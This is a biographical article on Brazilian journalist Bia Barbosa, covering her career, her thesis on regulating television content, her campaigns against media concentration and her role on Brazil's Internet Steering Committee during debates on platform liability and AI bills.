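# Bia Barbosa: Brazilian journalist and advocate for media regulation, digital rights and AI rules

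## Journalism training, newsrooms and the move into advocacy

Beatriz Costa Barbosa, who signs her work as Bia Barbosa, is a Brazilian journalist who campaigns on how her country regulates broadcasting, digital platforms and artificial intelligence. She coordinates advocacy at the Latin American office of Reporters Without Borders (RSF), an international organisation that defends press freedom and journalists. She also represents the "third sector", as non-profit civil society is known in Brazil, on the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), whose members come from government, business, civil society and academia. She is a director of DiraCom, a Brazilian organisation that works for democracy and the right to communication, which includes producing and circulating information as well as speaking and receiving it.

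Barbosa previously led Intervozes, a collective that has campaigned for communication as a human right since 2003. She was also an advocacy consultant for the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR, "Rights on the Net Coalition"), a network of more than 50 civil-society and academic organisations working on digital rights.

Most of the dates in Barbosa's career come from her own *Curriculum Vitae*, which is the only source for several jobs. Her degrees are better documented. *As iniciativas da sociedade civil para dar rumo democrático às políticas* (Barbosa and Brant, 2010) lists her journalism degree and her specialisation in human rights, both from the University of São Paulo (USP). Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Plataforma em defesa dos direitos digitais* (2023), a manifesto with biographies of the candidates for CGI.br, adds a master's in public policy from the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a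 business and public-administration school. People usually supply such biographical notes themselves, so the agreement between them shows that her account is consistent but does little to confirm it. The evidence for the master's is stronger because the thesis is public.

### Newsrooms in São Paulo and Paris

Barbosa studied journalism at USP from 1995 to 1999. As a student, she joined the leadership of the national body for communication students, according to *Bia Barbosa* (2006), a profile by Ashoka, the social-entrepreneurship network that made her a fellow that year. In October 2023 Coalizão Direitos na Rede credited her with 25 years of work for freedom of expression, which would mean she began around 1998, before her first listed newsroom job.

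In 2000 and 2001 she worked at *Veja*, a mass-circulation news magazine. Barbosa says she was a reporter, while Ashoka calls her an intern. She may have held both positions in turn, though neither says so. Only Ashoka describes what she gained from the job, saying that she refined her technique and learned how big media companies operate.

She then moved to Paris, where she took a course in French language and civilisation at the Sorbonne (2002-2003). She prepared website material for UNESCO, the UN's culture and education agency, in 2002, and the next year reported on social movements for the Brazilian service of Radio France International. Ashoka again describes this work as internships. According to Ashoka, she saw in France a communications system with rules meant to encourage plurality, support public media and promote national, regional and community participation. She concluded from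 the strong media in both France and Britain that regulation could act as a check without weakening the press.

That account is tidy, and it comes from an organisation with an interest in presenting its new fellow well. But it is consistent with her later choice to compare Brazil with France and the United Kingdom in her thesis.

### Carta Maior and the Herzog prize

Back in Brazil in 2003, Barbosa joined Carta Maior, an internet news agency, as a reporter and human-rights editor. She stayed until 2007 and returned in 2019-2020. From 2005 to 2006, she took the postgraduate course in human rights at USP's law school.

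She campaigned throughout this period. According to Ashoka, after her return she resumed conversations with journalist friends from her student years, and together they founded Intervozes. The imprint of Intervozes' *Vozes da Democracia* (2006), a book on the history of communication during Brazil's return to democracy, lists a Beatriz Barbosa among the members of the collective's governing bodies. Her CV lists Intervozes only from 2013, when she became executive coordinator, about ten years after she moved into advocacy.

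*Attacks on the Press 2005*, a report by the New York-based Committee to Protect Journalists, described conditions that Intervozes wanted to change: the Globo group dominated broadcasting, and regional politicians owned stations, particularly in the north-east. Community media organisations complained that year that the telecommunications agency, Anatel, had closed dozens of community radio stations.

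Barbosa says she also won the Vladimir Herzog prize for human rights in 2005. The prize is named after a journalist killed by agents of the military dictatorship in 1975. The organisers' *47º Prêmio Jornalístico Vladimir Herzog de Anistia e Direitos Humanos* (2025) dates the prize to 1978 and describes it as an award for journalists, photographers, writers and artists whose work upholds human rights.

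Barbosa's CV gives neither the title of the winning report nor its category. Thomaz Pires, reporting on the 31st edition for the news site Congresso em Foco, wrote that the winners in 11 categories received plaques and the runners-up received certificates of honourable mention. If the 2005 edition followed the same practice, Barbosa's use of *vencedora* ("winner") suggests a main prize rather than an honourable mention. Her CV is the only evidence for the award. The biographical notes of 2006, 2010 and 2023 do not mention it, but they are short and do not set out to list honours, so the omission means little.

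Barbosa continued to work as a journalist alongside her advocacy. Her CV lists freelance work for outlets including Reuters and *O Estado de S. Paulo*, and a month's professional exchange at Al Jazeera English in Doha in January 2012. It also lists her work from 2013 to 2020 as a columnist and editor on the website of the magazine *Carta Capital*, where she covered the issues she campaigned on, including freedom of expression and the regulation of media and platforms.

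### In the Chamber of Deputies

From 2010 to 2013 Barbosa was a parliamentary and press adviser in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Brazil's Congress. She worked for Ivan Valente, a federal deputy from the left-wing party PSOL, according to the acknowledgements of her thesis, where she thanks his staff for helping her fit the job around her studies. She would spend much of the next decade lobbying the Chamber.

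An ordinary bill starts in one house of Congress, and the other house reviews it. If the reviewing house passes the text unchanged, the bill goes to the president, who can sign it or veto all or part of it. Congress can override a veto with an absolute majority of deputies and an absolute majority of senators. If the reviewing house rejects the bill, it dies. If the reviewing house amends the bill, it returns to the house where it began, which can accept or reject the amendments but cannot add new ones.

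Much of the drafting happens in committee. The presiding officer of each house sends a bill to the standing committees that deal with its subject. In the Chamber, a bill that falls under too many committees goes to a special committee formed for that bill alone. The committee's chair names a rapporteur (*relator*), a member who hears the interested parties, negotiates with colleagues and writes an opinion. The rapporteur may recommend passing or rejecting the bill, or may offer a replacement text (*substitutivo*) that rewrites the whole bill. The committee votes on that opinion, and a major bill then normally goes to the full house. For an advocate, the rapporteur is usually the person to persuade, because everyone else reacts to the rapporteur's draft.

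Brazil's general AI bill, PL 2338, began in the Senate in 2023, and senators passed it in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies therefore became the reviewing house, and the Senate would make the final decision on any amendments the deputies adopted.

### What a broadcasting concession is

Brazilian television companies own their studios and programmes but not their channels. They broadcast over the electromagnetic spectrum, a limited public resource that the state licenses to public and private operators for a fixed period. Article 223 of the 1988 Constitution sets this period at ten years for radio and fifteen for television. The executive grants and renews concessions, subject to approval by Congress. Refusing to renew a concession requires the votes of at least two-fifths of Congress, and cancelling one before its term ends requires a court ruling.

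In her master's thesis, *Violações de direitos humanos e regulação de conteúdo na TV*, Barbosa (2013) traces the duties of licensed broadcasters to the Brazilian Telecommunications Code of 1962 and a decree of 1963, both still in force when she wrote. Stations had to give at least 5% of the daily schedule to news and five hours a week to educational programmes, and could fill no more than 25% of the schedule with advertising. The code protects the freedom to broadcast but allows the state to punish abuses of it, such as campaigns that discriminate by class, colour, race or religion. On paper, a company that meets its obligations has the right to renew its licence.

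Nearly everything Barbosa has argued about television is based on the legal status of broadcasters. Unlike a newspaper, which needs no licence to publish, a broadcaster provides a public service delegated by the state. In her view, the state therefore keeps the power to regulate how the broadcaster provides that service.

### The master's thesis

Barbosa took the FGV master's between 2011 and 2013, with a study period in France. In her thesis, she asked what the state does when a television channel violates someone's human rights. Her examiners approved it on 22 October 2013. She wrote that the course had given her a different view of the Brazilian state and of the importance of public policy.

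She compared Brazil's Ministry of Communications, Britain's Ofcom and France's Conseil supérieur de l'audiovisuel (CSA), which France merged into a new regulator, Arcom, in 2022. She read the laws and case files and interviewed 12 people, including officials of all three bodies, a federal prosecutor, and representatives of the French channel Canal+ and Britain's Channel 4. For Brazil, she chose broadcasts that federal prosecutors had already classed as violations and traced what the ministry did about them. She then looked for roughly similar cases in Britain and France. The cases fell into four groups: offence against minorities, violations of women's rights, religious discrimination, and the trivialisation of violence together with degrading language.

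Her main finding is that Brazil had relevant laws but mostly did not use them. The legislation was extensive but scattered, and the ministry generally applied only two provisions. One bars programmes that expose people to embarrassment, and the other bars discriminatory "campaigns". Officials interpreted "campaign" strictly, so a single racist or homophobic broadcast could go unpunished. The ministry shelved investigations into the networks Record and Rede Mulher after four years.

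Barbosa set the three systems side by side as they stood in 2013:

| | Brazil (ministry) | France (CSA) | United Kingdom (Ofcom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent regulator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monitors output without waiting for complaints | No | Yes | No |
| A panel decides cases | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadlines for a decision | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest fine | R$76,000 | 3% of revenue, or 5% for repeat offences | £250,000 or 5% of revenue, whichever is larger |
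| Can shorten or revoke a licence | No | Yes | Yes |

The fines are her most vivid example. When prosecutors took the channel RedeTV! to court over the programme *Tarde Quente*, it was charging R$13,424 for a 30-second advertisement, so less than three minutes of advertising would have paid the largest fine the ministry could impose. Penalties also did not accumulate for repeat offenders, so a station could break the rules year after year without losing its licence.

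Barbosa knew that many Brazilians would associate "content regulation" with the dictatorship's censors. Her answer was that she was defending penalties after broadcast. The American Convention on Human Rights, which Brazil ratified in 1992, forbids censorship before publication but allows the law to hold people responsible afterwards. She wanted an independent regulator, a detailed code so that stations would know the limits, and sanctions large enough to deter violations.

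The best reply in the thesis comes from Octavio Pieranti, the ministry director in charge of monitoring broadcasters. He told Barbosa in an interview that he shielded his analysts and had never felt pressure from the stations over individual cases. He doubted that any regulator could be wholly independent, since somebody has to appoint its heads. He also thought that a narrow policy with stated reasons was a clear improvement on having none, as had been the case at the ministry for decades. Barbosa partly concedes the point about appointments, noting that politicians choose the CSA's members and that a single majority could end up naming all of them. She adds that the CSA's budget depends entirely on the government.

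She also writes that she is not comparing how effective the three policies are, because Brazil had set no targets to measure against, yet her summary table rates the practical effect of regulation as "negative" in Brazil and "positive" in France and Britain, without addressing the inconsistency. Her cases cannot support those ratings. She picked the Brazilian ones because prosecutors had already found violations, so they show how the ministry handled bad broadcasts but not how common such broadcasts were. One of her British examples is evidence against the "positive" rating, since Ofcom fined MTV £255,000 in 2008 for breaches that had run for 15 months, after it had already warned the channels. The thesis does establish that the Brazilian ministry had weak tools and left most of its legal powers unused, which is a narrower but still damaging finding.

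Barbosa also worked on the subject outside the university. She was sub-editor of Varjão's *Violações de direitos na mídia brasileira*, a guide to monitoring rights violations in the media. ANDI, a children's-rights and communication group, produced the guide with Intervozes and federal prosecutors. Barbosa dedicated her thesis to her fellow activists at Intervozes and became the collective's executive coordinator the year she finished it.

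## Intervozes and the argument for regulating broadcasters

Intervozes is a collective of activists and communication professionals with headquarters in São Paulo and a presence in 15 states and the Federal District, according to Luvizotto, Napolitano and Trindade in *A informação sobre a democratização da comunicação no blog do Intervozes*. It monitors radio and television, publishes research, goes to court and lobbies Congress. Barbosa and her colleague Veridiana Alimonti spoke for the collective in an undated interview with the Association for Progressive Communications. One success they highlighted was a 2006 lawsuit in which Intervozes and federal prosecutors sued a television channel over human-rights violations and won airtime for a reply. The collective then coordinated 30 programmes, which showed more than 400 videos by independent producers.

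It is unclear exactly when Barbosa joined Intervozes, but her 2010 article with João Brant lists her as a member. She was its executive coordinator from 2013 to 2019.

In 2014 and 2015 she also represented Intervozes on the executive of the National Forum for the Democratisation of Communication (FNDC), an alliance of trade unions, professional bodies and media groups that grew out of a front formed in 1984. FNDC's *Revista do Fórum Nacional pela Democratização da Comunicação* (2015) also lists her as its editor. In the same years she wrote for *Carta Capital*, and Intervozes members wrote a weekly post for a blog on the magazine's website. Luvizotto and colleagues studied nine posts from January and February 2019, on subjects including a UN climate conference and São Paulo's use of patients' data. They found that the posts explained the issues in a way that encouraged readers to think, but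 the headlines didn't emphasise the main theme enough.

### Why freedom from censorship is not enough

Barbosa and Brant, then a fellow member of Intervozes and later a government official, start from the definition of freedom of expression in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Under that definition, everyone may hold opinions and may seek, receive and pass on information without interference. They accept that freedom but think it covers too little. Where most public debate passes through the mass media, people may be free from censorship and still have no way to reach an audience, because few have the means to produce and distribute information.

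Their remedy is the right to communication, which they treat as both individual and collective. The idea dates from the 1960s and developed through debates at UNESCO, which published the MacBride report on world communication in 1980. The United States and the United Kingdom did not support the report and left UNESCO in protest in 1984 and 1985, according to Martins (2015) in *Caminhos para a luta pelo direito à comunicação no Brasil*, an Intervozes guide that Barbosa helped to revise.

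Freedom of expression, as usually understood, mainly requires the state not to interfere, while the right to communication also requires it to remove the economic, social and technical barriers that keep whole groups off the air. Barbosa and Brant include public oversight of the media, popular participation in policy and fair access to technology among the guarantees of this right. In their view, good information from a few professional outlets is not enough, because people see the world differently and each group should be able to circulate its own view.

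This is a large claim, and they admit that its practical boundaries are blurred. They write that no country had ever built its communication policy entirely on this right. They speak of a right to be heard as well as to speak, but they do not deal with the difficulty that a government can give a group a channel without being able to give it viewers.

Intervozes tried to make the idea measurable. From 2005 it worked on indicators in seven groups:

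- the profile of the media system
- media and political power
- diversity of content
- access to the media
- public participation, monitoring and democratic management
- funding
- how people perceive their own representation and their right to communicate

Each indicator was to have a question, a method of measurement, an ideal value and a list of possible data sources. When the collective published the scheme in 2010, it had not yet decided how to grade the results or how much weight to give each indicator, so no one could yet use it to measure the right or tell whether Brazil was improving.

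### The 2009 conference

The media-reform movement began campaigning in 2006 for a national conference on communication, a format that Brazil already used for health and other policies. The federal government held one in 2009, after preparatory stages in every state. Barbosa and Brant write that about 15,000 people took part directly. The figure in the APC interview is higher, at more than 30,000, with no explanation of the difference.

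The conference approved 633 proposals. Delegates wanted the Constitution to recognise communication as a human right, and called for limits on media ownership, space for regional and independent production, and a ban on broadcasting licences for serving politicians. They also wanted the state to decriminalise unlicensed community broadcasting and create a National Communication Council with a central role in policy.

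According to Barbosa and Brant, 569 of the proposals passed by consensus or with more than 80% of the vote. But three of the most important opponents had walked out: the groups representing radio and television companies (Abert), newspapers (ANJ) and magazines (Aner). The votes are therefore not evidence of what those groups would have accepted. Business delegates still held 40% of the seats, and proposals on "sensitive" subjects needed 60% support. Barbosa and Brant call the business side's conditions blackmail, but those conditions make it harder to dismiss the majorities as activists agreeing with each other.

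Very little followed from the conference. A deputy, Paulo Henrique Lustosa, calculated that 222 of the proposals required action by Congress and that some was already under way on 148 of them. The minister in charge of government communication said the executive would only classify the proposals. In the 2026 study *Para Expressar a Liberdade*, Vieira Junior describes the conference as the first and only one of its kind and finds that neither the government nor Congress advanced a new media law.

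FNDC tried another approach in 2012, with a campaign that led to a "Democratic Media" bill and a public signature drive. According to Martins, the bill would have reserved 33% of channels for the public system and barred churches, elected politicians and politicians' close relatives from holding stations. It would also have required 30% regional output between 7 a.m. and midnight, and given each of 15 social groups an hour of airtime every six months. Luvizotto and colleagues report that the campaign never became a formal legislative proposal.

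### Old limits and missing laws

By 2018 Barbosa had spent five years running Intervozes, and the argument had become more legal. In *Reforma das comunicações*, an opinion article in a public-health journal, Barbosa and Martins (2018) base it on three articles of the Constitution. Article 220 prohibits media monopolies and oligopolies. Article 221 gives preference to educational, artistic, cultural and informative programmes, and article 223 provides that public, private and state broadcasting should complement one another. Congress had passed no laws on how to apply them, so all three had become "almost a dead letter".

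The existing ownership limits date from the dictatorship. A 1967 decree-law lets one owner hold up to five VHF television stations nationwide and no more than two in any state. Globo formally keeps to the limit, with five stations of its own. It reaches the rest of Brazil through affiliates, separate companies that carry a lead station's schedule. Martins cites 2009 research attributing about 90% of affiliates' output to the lead stations. The decree-law also forbids broadcasters to subordinate themselves to a body that sets a single direction for a chain of stations, but the ministry did not think the ban covered networks. It also treated companies with different registration numbers as different owners, even when their owners were related.

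Barbosa and Martins have a similar complaint about leasing, where a licence holder sells blocks of its schedule, often to churches. An Intervozes survey in 2014 found that two channels, Rede 21 and CNT, had sold about 92% of their airtime. Broadcasters defended leasing as advertising, but both channels would then have been far over the 25% advertising limit. The ministry said that no regulation covered leasing and that it could not act.

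Barbosa and Martins conclude that much of the reform needs new law, but that enforcing existing rules would reduce concentration and the illegal use of licences. Barbosa reached a similar conclusion about content in her thesis. The call for enforcement is also the most defensible part of the case for regulation, since a broadcaster can hardly call it censorship to enforce the terms of its licence.

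### The evidence on concentration and content

In their 2010 article, Barbosa and Brant write that the four largest broadcasters had 83.3% of the audience and 97.2% of advertising revenue. They list several sources in a note, including a competition-authority report, a 2009 media yearbook and a newspaper journalist, but do not specify which source each figure came from.

Later audience figures are lower. Martins puts the four largest groups at 69.4% in 2014, and the 2016 shares that Barbosa and Martins take from the ratings company Kantar Ibope add up to 70.6%. The sources may define audience differently, so this does not prove a decline. But the lower figures are hard to reconcile with the 2018 article's statement that concentration among the four main media groups was still growing, unless one counts their expansion into other media. Still, Globo had 36.9% of the television audience in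 2016, more than twice the share of its nearest rival.

For an international comparison, Barbosa and Martins cite the Media Ownership Monitor, which RSF and Intervozes carried out in Brazil in 2017. The project compares countries on indicators of risk to media pluralism, and Brazil did worse than the ten other countries studied. That ranking depends on which countries the project had covered by then. Intervozes was also hardly neutral, since it was campaigning for ownership limits at the time and Barbosa was its coordinator.

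The evidence on content comes from the monitoring project behind the ANDI guide that Barbosa sub-edited. In 2015 the project counted more than 4,500 rights violations in 28 crime programmes from ten states over 30 days, or about 160 per programme. The nine categories included disrespect for the presumption of innocence, incitement to violence, and identifying adolescents accused of offences. Even half that number would be alarming. But the researchers chose a genre notorious for such material, so the count is weak evidence about the rest of television. It also doesn't show that concentrated ownership caused the violations. A small independent station can humiliate a suspect as easily as a network can, so breaking up Globo would not end the practice.

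### The case on politicians who own stations

Brazilians call politicians' control of local broadcasting "electronic colonelism", after the rural bosses who once controlled both land and votes. Barbosa and Martins's main example dates from José Sarney's presidency, when the communications minister, Antônio Carlos Magalhães, handed out 1,028 licences. He issued a quarter of them in the month before the 1988 Constitution took effect, which they say was in return for support in the assembly drafting it.

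Article 54 of that Constitution bars members of Congress from owning, controlling or directing a company that receives a benefit under a contract with a public body. Intervozes drafted a challenge on this basis, and PSOL filed it in the Supreme Court in December 2011 as ADPF 246, an action alleging a breach of fundamental constitutional principles. Barbosa was working for a PSOL deputy at the time, but the 2018 article credits the collective as a whole. A second action, ADPF 379, followed in December 2015. It named 30 deputies and eight senators as partners in broadcasting companies, according to Congresso em Foco's *Partido quer político sem concessão de rádio e TV*.

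The law is less clear-cut than the campaigners suggest. Article 54 also forbids members of Congress to contract with public-service concession holders, but it exempts contracts with uniform clauses. An owner could argue that a broadcasting licence on standard terms falls under this exception and confers no special favour. Federal prosecutors had won some first-instance rulings against politicians' stations, but other courts disagreed. President Michel Temer took the opposite side from PSOL in *ADPF 429* (2017), an action against the rulings that barred politicians from owning stations.

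All three actions went to the same judge, Gilmar Mendes. The court had still not decided the matter in February 2021, more than nine years after the first filing, when PSOL (2021) asked it to cancel the licences concerned and order new tenders that excluded companies linked to elected politicians.

### The broadcasters' objection

Broadcasters formed Abert during the fight over the 1962 telecommunications code, when Congress overrode all 52 of President João Goulart's vetoes. Abert, ANJ and Aner argue that the reformers' proposals lead to censorship. Barbosa and Brant complain that the three associations constantly invoked the "monster of censorship", and FNDC reported in 2015 that media owners saw regulation as a curb on free expression.

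There is a serious argument behind this, although their opponents tend to treat it as a pretext. A government can influence a newsroom without banning a programme. If officials decide who keeps a licence, how much of the schedule goes to each kind of programme and how large the fines are, an owner may soften the coverage before anyone asks. Brazil had official censors until the 1980s, and article 220, which the reformers cite against monopolies, also prohibits all political, ideological and artistic censorship.

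The reformers sometimes made the suspicion more plausible. The FNDC magazine that Barbosa edited in April 2015 called for a new media law and, in the same issue, accused the press of slanting its coverage of corruption at the state oil company Petrobras to damage the government. FNDC's general coordinator cited the media's behaviour in the 2014 election as a reason to regulate. A media owner could reasonably read this as a plan to punish hostile reporting. Murilo Ramos, a communication scholar at the University of Brasília, considered the censorship charge false, but warned in the magazine that the governing Workers' Party strengthened it by bringing up regulation only when the party was under attack.

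President Dilma Rousseff, who had once joked that the only media control she wanted was the remote control, tried to answer the objection by separating ownership from content. In September 2014 she said that any sector with concentrated ownership needed regulation, but she continued to rule out regulating content. The distinction works in law, because a limit on the number of stations, or a ban on politicians owning them, applies regardless of what the stations broadcast. But Barbosa and her allies wanted to regulate content too. The Democratic Media bill combined ownership limits with programme quotas and guaranteed airtime, and article 221 is itself about content. Abert was therefore right that the reformers' proposals extended to programming, though that is not an argument against the ownership limits on their own.

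The dispute over an independent regulator is harder to settle, because each side can point to the same history. Barbosa can answer the fear of state control by arguing that politicians already control broadcasting, as the Sarney licences show, and that an independent body would take some of that power away. But the same politicians would have to create the body and not interfere with it. The best reason to doubt that they would is Barbosa and Martins's account of EBC, the public broadcaster Brazil set up in 2008. EBC had a supervisory council with a civil-society majority and a president with a fixed term. Temer's government abolished both protections in 2016 through a provisional measure that Congress then made law. The next year EBC spent only R$300 million of a planned R$708 million. A media regulator would need stronger protection than EBC had, and neither the 2010 nor the 2018 article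 explains how to provide it.

Barbosa and Martins have also argued that the internet does not make regulating broadcasters obsolete. In 2015 Martins cited a government survey in which 95% of respondents watched television and 73% did so every day, while only 48% of Brazilians used the internet. That was a good argument at the time, but it weakens as more people go online. Barbosa and Martins relied less on it in 2018. They noted that 39% of homes still had no internet access and that Globo had moved its programmes onto its own streaming service, but they mainly argued that concentration had reappeared online, with Google handling 95% of Brazilian search traffic and Facebook also owning WhatsApp and Instagram.

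This last point strengthens the broader argument about private control of information but weakens the argument about television. If Google and Facebook now decide much of what Brazilians see, a limit of five stations per owner matters less than it did in 1967. Barbosa and Martins also proposed lighter regulation for the new companies than for the old ones. They wrote that too much regulation could damage the internet's openness, but that having none might destroy its diversity, perhaps very soon.

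## The digital-rights coalition and the seat on the Internet Steering Committee

When Barbosa stopped running Intervozes in 2019, she became an advocacy consultant for Coalizão Direitos na Rede. She held the job until 2020 and, according to her CV, worked on disinformation, platform regulation and internet governance. She had already argued that the concentration she opposed in broadcasting was returning online, and the new job let her work on that directly.

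The coalition grew out of Marco Civil Já!, a campaign for the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on internet rights. The campaign's organisations expected more fights of the same kind, so in 2016 they published a joint declaration and kept working together. In a guide for voters in CGI.br's latest election, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2026) describes itself as a non-hierarchical network that works for universal internet access, privacy, freedom of expression online and a stronger CGI.br. The coalition has campaigned for a data protection authority and for a ban on facial recognition in policing.

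Coalizão Direitos na Rede has also shrunk, from 56 members in 2023 to 43 by July 2026. The think tanks ITS-Rio and Instituto Igarapé and the consumer association Proteste are among those no longer listed. Barbosa now takes part through DiraCom, which belongs to both the coalition and FNDC, the older media-reform alliance.

Her candidate biography in the 2023 manifesto credits her with actively helping to build and pass two laws, the Marco Civil and the 2018 data protection law (LGPD). It gives no examples, but her jobs at the time make the claim plausible. She was advising a deputy when the Marco Civil reached the Chamber, and she was running Intervozes when Congress passed each law. The coalition calls its role in the LGPD fundamental, but Barbosa didn't become its consultant until the year after that law passed.

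### What CGI.br can decide

CGI.br has overseen internet governance in Brazil since 1995. It sets guidelines for registering .br addresses and for allocating IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the network. A non-profit company, NIC.br, carries out its decisions and manages the money from domain registrations. The committee also recommends technical standards, commissions research and proposes rules, but it can't pass laws, fine companies or order platforms to remove posts.

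The Internet Steering Committee influences legislation indirectly. In 2009 it adopted a set of principles that included net neutrality, the rule that providers shouldn't favour or slow down traffic for commercial or political reasons. Those principles helped to shape the first draft of the Marco Civil, which made net neutrality law in 2014. The coalition doesn't give the committee all the credit, since activists, deputies and companies also worked on the text.

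The committee has 21 unpaid members. Business has four seats, the third sector four, and the scientific and technical community three. The coalition counts the other ten as government seats, although the committee's minutes list one of those ten members, Demi Getschko, as an internet expert. No sector has a majority, and members try to reach consensus. This gives the four third-sector representatives more weight than a simple vote would, but makes it harder for them to get a strong position adopted.

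### The elections of 2020, 2023 and 2026

Until 2003 the federal government appointed every member of the committee. Organisations outside government have since elected their own representatives for three-year terms. To vote in the third sector, a non-profit must have existed for two years, operate across at least one state and show some connection with internet issues. The last condition is easy to meet, because directors need only have attended three relevant events or courses in the previous three years.

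The third sector has four seats, but each organisation votes for only one candidate. The four candidates with the most votes become full members, and the next four become alternates. A coalition that runs several candidates therefore has to spread its supporters among them, because a popular candidate's spare votes don't transfer to allies.

Barbosa won her first term in 2020 and stood again in 2023, when the first round ran from 27 November to 1 December. In the minutes of its 15 December meeting, CGI.br (2023) recorded 281 approved organisations across all the elected sectors, 153% more than in the previous election, which implies about 111 in 2020. In the first round, 271 of the 281 voted.

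Barbosa, the lawyer Bianca Kremer and the professor Rodolfo Avelino, who had all signed the coalition's manifesto, won three of the four third-sector seats. Percival Henriques won the fourth. The minutes list the winners without their vote totals. The result is good evidence that the coalition could organise its voters, but much weaker evidence of what Brazilian civil society wanted, because so few organisations took part. Barbosa seemed aware of this problem. At the December meeting, she said the committee had to keep in touch with the new organisations after the election and encourage them to join its work.

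The manifesto also proposed limiting civil-society representatives to two terms, so that more people would learn how internet governance works. By that standard, the term Barbosa won in 2023 should be her last. She was still attending as a third-sector member in June 2026, according to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 19 de junho de 2026* (2026). The committee scheduled the next election for 9-13 November 2026, with the result due on 19 November. In July the coalition announced that it would run candidates, but it had not yet named them.

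The manifesto's signatories had wanted to review the government's part in other sectors' elections. Bucco (2026) reported in *Governo publica regras para eleições de 2026 do CGI.br* that the government still set the rules for 2026. Renata Mielli, the committee's coordinator, chaired the electoral commission, and appeals went to the full committee. Members seeking re-election could not take part in decisions about the election.

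### What Barbosa did with the seat

The coalition mostly credits its representatives on CGI.br as a group, but Barbosa's biography describes her own work during her first term. She coordinated the committee's advisory group on digital inclusion and its Youth programme, which trains young people in internet governance and helps them attend international meetings. She also helped plan privacy seminars and belonged to the working groups on platform regulation and diversity.

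According to the December 2023 minutes, Barbosa asked the committee to approve a two-day seminar in Brasília on "meaningful connectivity". The manifesto uses this term to mean daily internet access on a suitable device, at broadband speed and an affordable price. Barbosa wanted to use the seminar to launch a forthcoming study by Cetic.br, the committee's research centre, that measured connectivity with nine indicators. She also wanted people with poor connections to speak there.

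Maximiliano Martinhão of the Communications Ministry cited official figures showing that 91.5% of Brazilians had internet access. Barbosa said she trusted Cetic.br's data more. The dispute mattered because nearly everyone in a country can have internet access while many have only a phone and a small data allowance.

Martinhão then complained that the inclusion group was making decisions without telling the full committee. Barbosa replied that his ministry was on the group's mailing list and that the minutes contained her regular reports. He asked her to send them. Mielli supported the seminar but proposed that the full committee approve the final programme. Barbosa could get a subject onto the agenda, but she needed support from colleagues in other sectors to make much progress on it.

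At the same meeting she raised PL 113/2020, a bill that would have changed the Marco Civil's rules on storing personal data. She thought it would greatly expand surveillance and wanted the committee to take a position by the end of January. Members agreed to debate it at their next meeting and invite specialists.

The diversity work began during her first term, when the committee had four women members for the first time. The women representing the third sector and academia asked for a working group, which published collections of articles on gender, race and technology. Barbosa co-organised two of the collections, along with an agenda of proposals based on consultations with more than 100 women. The manifesto went further and called for a quota of at least 30% for women and Black people on CGI.br. Barbosa welcomed the election of Kremer and Avelino, who are both Black, as symbolically important.

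Barbosa also attended the UN's annual Internet Governance Forum as part of her work for the committee, including the October 2023 meeting in Kyoto. She justified that trip in *Relatório de Participação em Viagem Internacional* (Barbosa, 2023) by describing the forum as the main international meeting on internet governance.

In June 2023 she took a second advisory post, a civil-society seat on Congress's Social Communication Council. The council writes studies, opinions and recommendations when Congress asks for them. The 2009 conference had wanted a national council with a much larger, central role in policy. Members serve two-year terms, so hers was due to end in mid-2025. The Senate lists other people in the civil-society seats in the council's seventh membership.

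### The 2023 manifesto on AI and platforms

The manifesto contained 11 commitments for the new term on CGI.br. Its paragraph on AI was fairly general and didn't name a bill or propose specific duties for AI developers. The candidates thought that bills then before Congress weakened people's rights in the mistaken belief that this would help innovation. They wanted civil society to have a real part in writing the law, and they asked CGI.br to follow the bills closely and open its AI observatory to more outside contributions. Their clearest demand on AI, listed under privacy, was an end to facial recognition in public security.

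Under article 19 of the Marco Civil, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. There were exceptions, including one for intimate images published without consent. The rule protected lawful speech because a complaint alone, even from someone powerful, gave a company no legal reason to delete a post. But a victim might have to go to court while the post kept spreading.

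The candidates wanted to keep article 19 as the general rule and use PL 2630, the "fake news bill", to add other duties. Large platforms would have to publish more about how they operate, account for their decisions and answer for abuses in moderating content. In the manifesto, the candidates also supported payment for journalism, measures against monopolies and more attention to children's rights.

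This approach tries to regulate a company's systems without making it answer for every post. The distinction is sensible, but PL 2630 did not fully keep to it. The 2023 draft in the Chamber would have made platforms jointly liable for harm from posts they were paid to promote. It would also have made them liable in some cases if they failed in a duty of care over certain kinds of illegal content. The manifesto's signatories could still describe article 19 as the general rule, but it would have had important exceptions.

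### The case against PL 2630

The Senate passed the bill in June 2020 and sent it to the Chamber, where it became one of the main political fights of 2023. Google's Brazilian search page linked to the company's criticism of the bill, and Telegram sent users a message attacking it. Opposition deputies called it the "censorship bill".

The companies had money at stake, but their argument about incentives was good. If a platform risks a penalty for keeping an illegal post and almost nothing for deleting a legal one, it will delete doubtful posts. It also has to make these decisions quickly and in huge numbers, often about jokes, accusations or political insults that a judge would find difficult to assess. Small publishers and unpopular speakers would suffer most, because they are least able to contest a removal.

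Legislators also argued, as broadcasters had when they opposed a media regulator, that a government could use the body enforcing the law to pressure its critics. The rapporteur, Orlando Silva, removed a proposed supervisory agency from the bill before the planned vote. This eliminated one target of criticism but left open who would enforce the law. Opponents could also point out that the bill extended parliamentary immunity to social media, which gave politicians more protection than ordinary users.

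Supporters pointed out that platforms already removed posts under their own rules, often with little explanation, and that PL 2630 would have given users notice and a way to appeal. This would have helped people whose posts a company had wrongly deleted, but platforms would still have had an incentive to delete too much, since many users never appeal and a correction can come too late to matter.

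The Chamber never voted on the bill itself. Deputies agreed to fast-track it in April 2023. On 2 May, the day of the planned vote, Silva asked for more time, and the Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, took the bill off the agenda. In April 2024 Lira said the text had no future and announced a working group to write a new one. The group never brought a replacement to a vote.

### The Supreme Court's ruling on liability

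The Supreme Court acted before Congress did. On 26 June 2025 it decided by eight votes to three that article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it did not protect fundamental rights well enough. The court set out new rules that apply until Congress passes a law:

- For most illegal content, a platform can be liable if it receives a complaint and fails to act, even without a court order.
- For defamation and other offences against a person's honour, the court-order rule remains.
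- For paid or boosted posts and networks of bots, the court presumes that the platform is liable unless it shows that it acted diligently and in reasonable time.
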